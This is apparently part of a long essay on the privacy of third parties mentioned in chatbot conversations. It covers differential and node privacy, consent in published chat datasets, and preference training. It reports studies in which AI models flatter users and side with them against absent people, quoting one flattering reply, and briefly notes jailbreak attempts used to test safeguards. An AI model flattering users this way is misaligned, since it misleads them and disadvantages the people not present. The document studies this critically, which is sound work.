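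To measure the effect of favouring papers with few authors, the researchers also trained models on random selections of the same size, with the same noise but no limit per author. These models did noticeably better, by about as much as performance drops when ε is reduced by a factor of 1.4 or more. Random selections of papers with many authors did at least as well as random selections from the whole collection, so the greedy algorithm was dropping some of the most useful examples.

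Keeping more papers with many authors didn't help, because it left the researchers with fewer papers overall, and the extra effect of noise outweighed the benefit. It did improve results in an artificial task that they designed to study the problem.

The bias could matter more for chat logs. An abstract with ten authors reads much like one with two, but a family argument among ten people can include alliances and interruptions that a conversation between two people can't. The greedy algorithm would remove many group conversations, as a veto would.

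The experiments on abstracts don't show how well a model performs under strong protection, because the researchers only tested values of ε from 4 to 64, and even 4 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 55. They also calculated the noise as if they had used larger batches than they did, a common research practice, to estimate what a developer with more computing power could achieve.

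### Hiding a person's contacts as well

Ganesh and colleagues did not claim node privacy, because one extra person can completely change which emails their algorithm selects. Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues (2026), in *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections*, illustrate the problem with a chain of people. Suppose P has written to Q, Q to R, R to S, and S to T, and the limit is one email per person. The greedy algorithm goes along the chain and keeps P–Q and R–S. If O, who has written to P, is added at the start, the algorithm keeps O–P, Q–R and S–T instead, so the two selections have no email in common. In a long enough chain, adding one person could change thousands of the selected emails, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of one.

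Aden-Ali and colleagues found that the total effect of the emails can remain stable even if the selection changes. Suppose O–P, Q–R and S–T would each raise one of the model's weights by 1, while P–Q and R–S would not change it. If the algorithm goes along the chain, the total effect rises from 0 to 3 when O joins. If it instead processes the emails with the largest effect first, it keeps Q–R and S–T without O and also keeps O–P when O joins, so the total rises only from 2 to 3. The researchers proved that with this ordering, adding one person never changes the total by more than the limit on emails per person, provided that no single email has an effect greater than 1.

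Bobocea and Smith used this result to build the first training method with full node privacy for records that join two people. An email can affect each weight differently, so at every step their software has to sort and select the emails separately for each number in a long list. They compared the method with a version of Ganesh and colleagues' algorithm on two tasks.

| | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
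| Task | Predict from a comment whether its writer voted for or against a would-be administrator | Sort comments into nine types, such as question or disagreement |
| Data | About 160,000 votes, 10,900 users | About 50,000 comments, 54,000 users |
| Weights in the model | 384 | 27,017 |
| Average training time, fixed-graph privacy | 11 seconds | 8 minutes 47 seconds |
| Average training time, node privacy | 3 minutes 58 seconds | 5 hours 18 minutes |

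The two methods were about equally accurate at every privacy level. On the Wikipedia task, the node-private model was slightly better at ranking votes from least to most likely to be favourable, but its probabilities were usually less reliable. In these tests, hiding people's contacts added a lot of time but barely reduced accuracy. Both methods worked best with low limits. On Reddit, the best limit was one or two comments per person, although the busiest user had 176.

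The method is far from ready for a chatbot. The larger model had about 27,000 weights, while large language models have billions. Each training step on the Reddit data also needed about 11 gigabytes of temporary storage. Bobocea and Smith chose their settings by looking at the data without privacy protection, so the guarantee covers each training run but not the choice of settings.

Aden-Ali and colleagues also designed a method that selects emails only once, before training. It gives each person a slightly random limit, which stops one new person from causing a long series of changes. The method could save much of the time. Their proofs, like Bobocea and Smith's, cover only records that join two people. Extending them to larger groups, such as a chat between Alice, Ben and Carla, is an open problem.

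### Attributing Alice's chat

An email lists its sender and recipients, and Ganesh and colleagues assume that such information is readily available. The vendor's record of Alice's conversation lists only her account. Ben and Carla's names appear only in the text she pasted, and Dev would be missing even from the original group chat's member list. The vendor would probably attribute the whole conversation to Alice.

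That still gives Dev some protection. If his diagnosis appears only in Alice's conversations, a guarantee that covers everything from her account also covers it. The same is true of Ben and Carla's messages and the neighbour's voice, and the vendor doesn't need to know that any of these people exist.

The vendor needs to treat Alice's account as one unit. Software often divides long texts into pieces for training, and a developer may count each piece as a unit. If Alice's chat is divided into ten pieces and ε is 1 for each, the limit for the whole chat can be as weak as an ε of 10.

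A bigger problem is that relatives talk about the same things. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who tells a friend about her divorce. The friend then mentions it to someone else in a separate conversation. Deleting all the woman's messages, or even her whole conversation with the friend, leaves the second conversation in the training data.

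Similarly, Ben, Carla and two other cousins might each ask a chatbot about Dev's illness. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and note that the guarantee gets weaker but doesn't disappear. If the diagnosis appears in five accounts and ε is 1 for each, ε is 5 for all five together. The probability that the model names Dev's illness could then rise by a factor of about 148 instead of 2.7, and the allowance δ grows as well. The illness is just as private as it was when one relative mentioned it, but the guarantee now protects it much less.

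### What it would take to include Dev

To give Dev a guarantee of his own, the vendor would have to attribute to him every conversation that reveals something about him. Its software would need to recognise that "Dev" in Carla's message is the same man as "my cousin" in Ben's, and not someone else called Dev. It would also have to detect indirect references. In Brown and colleagues' example, the friend replies to news of the divorce by asking about custody of the children, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it.

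Brown and colleagues thought in 2022 that the available software couldn't make connections like these. Current language models could probably make many of them, but each conversation they missed would fall outside Dev's guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues write that datasets with perfect labels for every person involved essentially never exist. Even labeling account holders is difficult, because some people have two accounts and others share one.

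Good labels would create their own privacy problem, because the vendor would need a permanent identifier for Dev, who has never used its product, and a list of the conversations about his health. For photos, it might have to identify people's faces. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to attribute each record to one person, but that would leave Dev no better off than before.

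Attributing records to more people would also remove more conversations from training. Alice's chat would belong to at least four people, and the software would drop it if any of them had reached the limit. Someone thousands of users discuss, such as a politician, would reach the limit almost immediately, and the software would then drop nearly every other conversation about that person. The vendor could exempt public figures, but would then have to decide who counts as one.

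Dev's sister, Esha, is the hardest person to include because nobody mentions her. To protect her from the inference that she may have the illness, the software would have to make that inference itself.

A simpler approach is to keep accounts as the units and choose a smaller ε. If ε is 0.2 for each account, it is 1 for a fact that appears in five accounts. This would require more noise and probably make the model worse, but the vendor wouldn't have to keep a file on Dev. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend audits that measure risks beyond the chosen unit. For example, the vendor could invent a person, mention that person's illness in chats from several test accounts, and check whether the trained model reveals it.

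### Whether the guarantee can replace consent

A vendor could argue that if its model would be almost the same without Dev's diagnosis, training does almost nothing to him, so he has nothing to consent to. When ε is small, this is a good response to the worry that the model will repeat his diagnosis. It is better than a general assurance that one chat barely changes a model, because the vendor can state a limit on the change and outside experts can check how it trained the model. The guarantee also protects people the vendor can't reach, and Dev doesn't have to find out from a consent request that Carla told the family.

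But the guarantee applies only to the trained model and what people can learn from it. The vendor has the full text of the chat before it adds noise during training. Reviewers can read Carla's message, hackers can steal it, and the vendor can keep it for years, whatever the value of ε. If Dev mainly objects to strangers reading about his illness, differential privacy doesn't address his objection.

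The guarantee also doesn't limit what the model is used for. An insurer's model for recognising families with hereditary illnesses could be differentially private, because it would hardly depend on any one chat. Ben might be willing to help train a chatbot but not that model, and he could have made that choice if the vendor had asked for his consent.

Whether the vendor still needs Dev's consent depends on what it owes him. If it owes him only a duty not to expose his illness to others, a strong privacy guarantee, together with secure storage and no human review, might fulfil that duty without his consent. If it also has a duty not to use his diagnosis at all, the guarantee reduces the harm, but using the diagnosis without his consent still wrongs him.

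It also matters who chooses ε, because a larger value gives the vendor a better model while Dev, who has no say, bears most of the extra risk. A regulator could set a maximum for conversations about other people, or refuse to give a vendor credit for a guarantee with an ε of 10. Under the European balancing test, a small ε would be a useful safeguard because it works even if Dev never hears about the training. It would count in the vendor's favour, but the vendor would still have to justify collecting and storing the chat.

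Brown and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that one user can't properly consent to training on private information that several people share, because everyone who holds it would have to agree. They also think differential privacy can't make up for this, since the same secret may appear in many people's text. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to make public. This would keep out Dev's diagnosis, but also every harmless private chat that its participants would have gladly contributed. Developers would still have to check public text, because people sometimes post leaked emails or private details about others.

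Brown and colleagues suggest a compromise that would suit Alice well. A vendor could train a general model on public text, and software on Alice's phone could adapt her own copy to her conversations. Nobody else would use that copy, and the vendor would never receive the family chat. Dev could still complain that Carla had broken a confidence, but would have little reason to complain about the vendor. The drawback is that nothing Alice's copy learned about calming a family argument would help anyone else.

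## Third parties in preference logs and deployment transcripts

Vendors hold many chats like Alice's family chat, which would never reach them if the model learned from her only on her own phone. They use some in preference logs, to train models towards answers people like, and others as deployment transcripts, to see how a released model behaves. Outsiders can't inspect these records, so the closest substitutes are datasets that researchers have published.

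### Who consented to the published datasets

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. Users had to accept an agreement covering research, product development and publication, then click OK on a second message saying that their data might be published or shared. This process is much clearer than a default account setting, but only users saw it. When Zhao and colleagues discuss ethics, they consider the risk that users will accidentally reveal personal information, but don't mention the people users write about.

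*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from a free website where people could chat with 25 models or compare two side by side. Users consented by accepting the site's terms. The collection is less typical of ordinary use because, as *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out, people came to the site to probe and compare models.

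For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people to talk to 21 models and score the answers. An ethics board approved the project, and every participant gave informed consent. One type of conversation invited participants to discuss something important to them, such as family and relationships, so a participant could describe a sister who had not consented.

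Other datasets consist almost entirely of stories about absent people. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 of these posts to test AI models. Only the writers, not the partners, relatives and flatmates they described, had a choice about publishing these stories.

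| Dataset | Contents | Who agreed, and how | Protection for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Users, through an agreement and a second confirmation | Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | One million conversations with 25 models | Users, by accepting terms of use | "Best efforts" to leave out conversations with personal details |
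| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with scored answers | Paid participants, through informed consent | A check for personal details, and terms that forbid identifying anyone |
| Reddit posts in Cheng and colleagues | 2,000 disputes with readers' verdicts | Writers, by posting in public | Whatever details the writer left out |

Consent procedures for users are still improving. *EduWild* (2026) presents transcripts from chatbots that teachers built for their courses. The researchers replaced personal information with placeholders and obtained informed consent from both the teachers and the people who used the chatbots, but they had no procedure for asking people who were only mentioned in the conversations.

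Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Story*, found WildChat conversations in which journalists at two news agencies had used the chatbot to write articles. One journalist had pasted in a complete WhatsApp conversation with a source, including the source's phone number and sensitive details about the source's children, such as health conditions. The journalist must have clicked through both consent screens, but the children, like Dev, had not. The researchers reported the conversations they had identified to the dataset's creators, who removed them from the public version. Anyone who had already downloaded the dataset could still have a copy.

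### Ratings, flags and opt-outs in company logs

Whether companies train on their chat logs depends on settings that few people change. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK and found that only 7 per cent had opted out of training. Many wrongly believed that a model could unlearn their information afterwards. So Dev has little protection even if Alice's vendor gives her a simple way to opt out.

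Christakis found that opt-outs also have exceptions. A rating overrides an opt-out at OpenAI and xAI, and a safety flag overrides it for safety work at Anthropic. The override for flags is easier to defend, because people who wanted to misuse a chatbot would opt out if that also stopped safety checks. This reasoning doesn't apply to ratings. When a user rates a chat, the company can ask for permission to train on it, and could offer to use only the answer instead of the whole conversation. Neither override takes account of the other people in the chat.

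Sharing features can expose third parties even more widely. King and colleagues found that Amazon removed users' names from chats they had shared from its Nova chatbot, then made the chats available to search engines. If Alice shared her chat this way, removing her name would protect her but leave the names of Ben, Carla and Dev in the text. OpenAI withdrew a similar feature after public criticism.

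### Advice that takes the account holder's side

Preference logs raise another problem that privacy measures don't solve. When Alice rates advice about her quarrel with Carla, she records whether she liked it, but Carla never sees the advice. If users tend to like answers that take their side, training on their ratings will produce a model that favors them over people who aren't in the conversation.

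Suppose a log compares two answers to quarrels like Alice's. One tells the user that she is right, and the other explains how her cousin may see things. If 65 per cent of users prefer the first answer, a reward model that fits their choices will score it higher by

ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62.

A million more ratings from users would only make this estimate more precise. Now suppose the cousins could rate the answers too, and only 20 per cent of them preferred the first. Giving the two groups equal weight, 42.5 per cent would prefer it, and the difference in scores would become

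ln(0.425 / 0.575) ≈ −0.30.

Training would then favour the second answer. The percentages are invented, but they show that the result can depend on who gets to rate.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether chatbots take the user's side and whether users like it. This tendency to flatter or agree too readily is called sycophancy. They first found that, across all their tests, 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where voters had sided against the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The human figure for these posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. Like the models, the voters had heard only the writer's side.

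Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked a model whether it had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user seemed to have "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The example doesn't include the girlfriend's account, which might have been different.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit's readers had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some participants received replies that endorsed their behaviour, and others received replies that disapproved. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

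| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsing replies on feeling right (seven-point scale) | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute; researchers also varied how warm the reply was | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute; researchers also varied whether they attributed the reply to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

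Of the participants who had received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsing replies. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Even so, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. If they had been clicking a thumbs-up button, the log would probably have recorded more approval for the replies that were worse for the absent person.

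Participants only reported their intentions straight after one exchange, and nobody checked what happened to the relationships. The experiments compared flattering replies with disapproving ones, so the figures combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but readers often took those as approval. The researchers also didn't train a model on the ratings. It is still reasonable to infer that users' preferences would make a model more sycophantic, since vendors train models to produce answers that people rate highly.

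The finding has held up as the research has expanded. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version in *Science* added the experiment comparing replies attributed to people with replies attributed to AI. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

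In July 2026, *Science* published a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agreed that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy but questioned the comparison with humans. According to extracts in a blog post, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers replied that they had deliberately compared chatbots with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, because many users see a chatbot as neutral. They left open whether close friends would be more or less critical.

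Carla finds this reply persuasive. A friend of Alice's might flatter her as much as a chatbot does, but Alice would know that her friend was on her side. Participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some people's preferences may conflict with other people's interests. They also simulated different groups choosing a model. When only men or only white people chose, people outside that group tended to get a model they rated lower. Those people were users, so their own ratings could reveal the problem, but no sample of users who ask for advice about Carla includes her.

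Letting Carla and Ben rate the advice is only a partial solution. If Ben were violent, he would give a low rating to advice that helped Alice leave him, and a model that learned from his ratings would be more dangerous. Independent readers would be better judges, particularly if they had to consider everyone affected and knew the signs of abuse. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

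Privacy measures could make the bias worse. If the vendor deletes Carla's messages from the log, the reward model is trained only on Alice's description of the quarrel. For this use, Carla may be better off if the vendor keeps what she wrote and changes the details that identify her.

### An argument for using transcripts without consent

Sycophancy also gives vendors a good reason to study real conversations, since they can't correct a bias they haven't noticed. A vendor could defend using deployment transcripts without third parties' consent as follows:

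1. Real use reveals failures that staged tests miss.
2. Finding and fixing those failures benefits everyone, including third parties.
3. After de-identification, the risk to any third party is small.
4. A company may use information about people without their consent if doing so benefits them and the risk to them is small.
5. So a company may use deployment transcripts for safety without third parties' consent.

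Zheng and colleagues found harmful messages in their dataset that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed. They trained a small model on examples from the dataset to recognise such messages, which raised its score on a difficult test from 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. They also tested six models with 50 real attempts to get around models' safeguards, which succeeded between 16 and 74 per cent of the time. Models also fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat transcripts after excluding hostile and sexually explicit ones.

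An opponent could answer that testers don't always need other people's chats. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the prompts WildChat users tried in order to get around safeguards were exact copies of texts circulating online, where testers could have collected them. Volunteers can also reveal a lot, as the 800 people who discussed their own conflicts did.

But volunteers are least useful for studying the most serious failures. Cheng and colleagues steered participants towards fairly minor conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. No responsible researcher would ask someone to consult an experimental chatbot about a partner who is threatening them. The first premise is therefore convincing for rare and serious failures. It supports examining conversations that may contain them, but does not by itself justify keeping every conversation for years.

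Third parties benefit only if the vendor looks for harm to them. A safety team that checks whether users receive dangerous instructions may never notice that the chatbot encourages them to blame their relatives. Ben and Carla would gain more if the team also checked for one-sided advice, help with stalking and unnecessary disclosure of other people's secrets. Researchers showed that this is possible when they used the Reddit posts about absent people to expose a bias against such people, without needing to know who anyone was.

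Even then, the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the risk. Better advice may help thousands of people in Carla's position later, while her own messages stay in a safety archive. That can be acceptable if the risk to her is very small, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

**The risk after de-identification.** WildChat's creators had already used software to remove personal details when Mireshghallah and colleagues examined the dataset, but the software often missed details in unusual formats and left in one real passport number. Almost 15 per cent of queries mentioned sensitive topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that software for finding names isn't designed to catch. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the creators removed more information after researchers alerted them.

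Text can also identify people without naming them. Brigham and colleagues traced 78 conversations to the two news agencies and matched the chatbot's drafts to 111 published articles. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used scrambled internet addresses in a larger version of WildChat to group conversations that might come from the same user. This grouping was useful for studying how people's habits change, but several chats from one person contain more clues about that person's family than a single chat.

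Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that de-identification is increasingly inadequate, because outsiders can combine a dataset with information from elsewhere. Language models probably make this worse, since they can compare large amounts of text much faster than a person can. Relatives may need only the words "my cousin" to recognise Dev.

A vendor can reply that its transcripts are not public. If only a few trained staff can open a few de-identified chats, and the vendor deletes them soon afterwards, few people will have the chance to identify Dev. The third premise is plausible under those conditions, but much less so for a public dataset, because nobody can control what downloaders do with it or predict what information they will have in ten years.

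**Benefit and permission.** The fourth premise is too permissive. It would allow a company to read anyone's private letters whenever the company thought that doing so would benefit them. Dev might also object to strangers using his diagnosis even if he agreed that the risk was tiny. Research ethics boards do waive consent, but they also ask whether researchers could manage without the information, and someone other than the researchers makes the decision.

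The argument is much stronger if the vendor must also meet both of those conditions. It must be unable to find the failure in a less intrusive way, and people outside the safety team must approve and check the rules. Dev's objection still matters, but it seems outweighed if the vendor removes his diagnosis wherever the investigation doesn't need it.

### Safety checks and commercial improvement

The revised argument doesn't cover ordinary product improvement. A vendor that wants its chatbot to sound warmer or write better emails can pay volunteers, as Kirk and colleagues did, or use chats involving only a consenting user. The benefit also goes mainly to the vendor and its customers. Pointing out that better advice may also help customers' relatives isn't an adequate defense, because it would justify almost any product and doesn't show that the vendor needs Carla's messages.

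The boundary between safety and capability uses is hard to enforce. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated four uses for their dataset, two mainly for safety (training a moderation tool and testing safeguards) and two mainly for making models more capable (training a chatbot to follow instructions and writing difficult questions to compare models). The WildChat agreement also listed research, service improvement and product development together. Once a company holds the text, it can easily move it from one use to another.

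Reducing sycophancy is both a safety measure and a potential product improvement, since it protects Carla from biased advice and may also make the product better for Alice. A vendor shouldn't have to give up a safety measure because it is also good for business. It could keep safety transcripts in a separate store, use them only to detect, test and correct a specified failure, and bar their use in general training. If correcting the failure requires training, the vendor could write new examples that show the same problem without using the family's words.

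### What each safeguard protects and costs

Vendors have several ways to reduce the risk to third parties, and most address different parts of it.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, numbers and other details that software can find | Misses telling facts; may remove the context that makes an answer good or bad |
| Rewriting or synthetic replacement | The original wording and, if done well, identities | Can copy real details; may smooth away unusual failures |
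| Excluding sensitive records | Diagnoses, accusations and similar secrets | Leaves the model untested where bad advice does most harm |
| Aggregate analysis | Everyone in the chats from curious or careless staff | Software still processes the chats; rare failures may disappear |
| Short retention | Everyone, from later leaks and new uses | Makes old failures harder to investigate; doesn't undo training |
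| A channel for outsiders' requests | People who discover that a record mentions them | Does little for people who don't know; the vendor must check who is asking |
| A panel that includes non-users | Interests that the vendor and its customers overlook | Takes time; achieves little unless the vendor must follow its decisions |

Synthetic data avoids the problem if the writer never used real chats, since an invented family has no privacy to lose. But if a model trained on real chats generates the data, Ponomareva and colleagues warn that it may reproduce specific details or nearly copy a record. Adding differential privacy reduces this risk, but it preserves broad trends better than unusual cases, so it suits a vendor that wants typical family quarrels more than one looking for a rare and dangerous answer.

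Excluding sensitive chats has a similar drawback. About 4 per cent of the conversations that Mireshghallah and colleagues examined concerned healthcare. A vendor could drop these from general training without losing much, but a safety team that never looked at them might miss dangerous medical advice from the chatbot.

Tran and colleagues mention Anthropic's Clio as a way to study conversations while protecting privacy. In Clio, a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. An analyst might therefore learn that many people ask for help with family arguments without reading about Alice's.

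Aggregate analysis works well for finding common problems. It is less useful for a failure that has happened only a few times, because the step that protects people in small groups can also hide the failure. An analyst also can't tell from a general description exactly what the chatbot got wrong. A vendor could start with aggregate analysis and open individual chats only when a pattern or a safety flag gave it a specific reason.

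The WhatsApp case shows that a channel for outsiders can work but is hard for the people affected to use. The dataset's creators acted when Brigham and colleagues contacted them, but Brigham and colleagues were researchers looking for sensitive conversations. The source and the children would have had to find the dataset themselves, and outsiders can't search a company's log at all.

A panel could represent people who don't know they are in the records. Its members might include someone who works with victims of domestic violence, a patient with a hereditary illness, and people who don't use chatbots. They wouldn't need to read private chats. They could decide which purposes count as safety, how long the vendor may keep transcripts, and which harms to absent people the vendor must test for.

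### Handling Alice's chat

The right treatment of the family's messages depends on what the vendor wants to do with them.

| Part of the record | General training | Preference training | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla's messages | Leave out | Rewrite with different names and events, but keep both sides of the quarrel | Open only to investigate a possible failure |
| Dev's diagnosis | Delete | Delete, or replace with an unrelated problem | Delete unless the failure involves it |
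| The neighbour's voice | Delete | Delete | Delete unless the failure involves it |
| Alice's rating | Ignore | Treat as one opinion alongside those of independent readers | Use as a clue to which answers need checking |
| Storage | Keep no copy for this purpose | Delete the original after rewriting it | Delete within weeks unless an investigation is open |

General training is the weakest reason to use the chat. The vendor can learn how families argue from people who have agreed to help, and one quarrel adds almost nothing. If the vendor removed everything Ben, Carla and the neighbour said, little would remain except Alice's request for advice, so dropping the whole conversation would be simpler and safer.

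Preference training needs more of the text, but it doesn't need the family's own words. A careful rewrite could turn the cousins into colleagues and the family chat into a dispute about a holiday rota, while keeping who criticised whom and how strongly. Independent readers would then judge whether the advice was fair to the absent colleagues as well as useful to the person asking. If a vendor isn't willing to pay for this, it should leave advice about personal conflicts out of its preference log, because training on Alice's click alone would teach the model to please her.

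Safety analysis is the best reason to use the chat, but it usually requires only a small part of it. Suppose a classifier flags the conversation because Ben wrote something threatening. A reviewer needs to see the threat and the chatbot's response, but not Dev's diagnosis. If the chatbot had told Alice, without her asking, that Dev's sister might have inherited the same illness, the reviewer would need the diagnosis to understand the mistake. The vendor could then invent a family with a similar medical history, check whether its newer models make the same disclosure, and delete the original chat. Safety analysis is also the only one of the three uses likely to help Esha, whom redaction can't protect.
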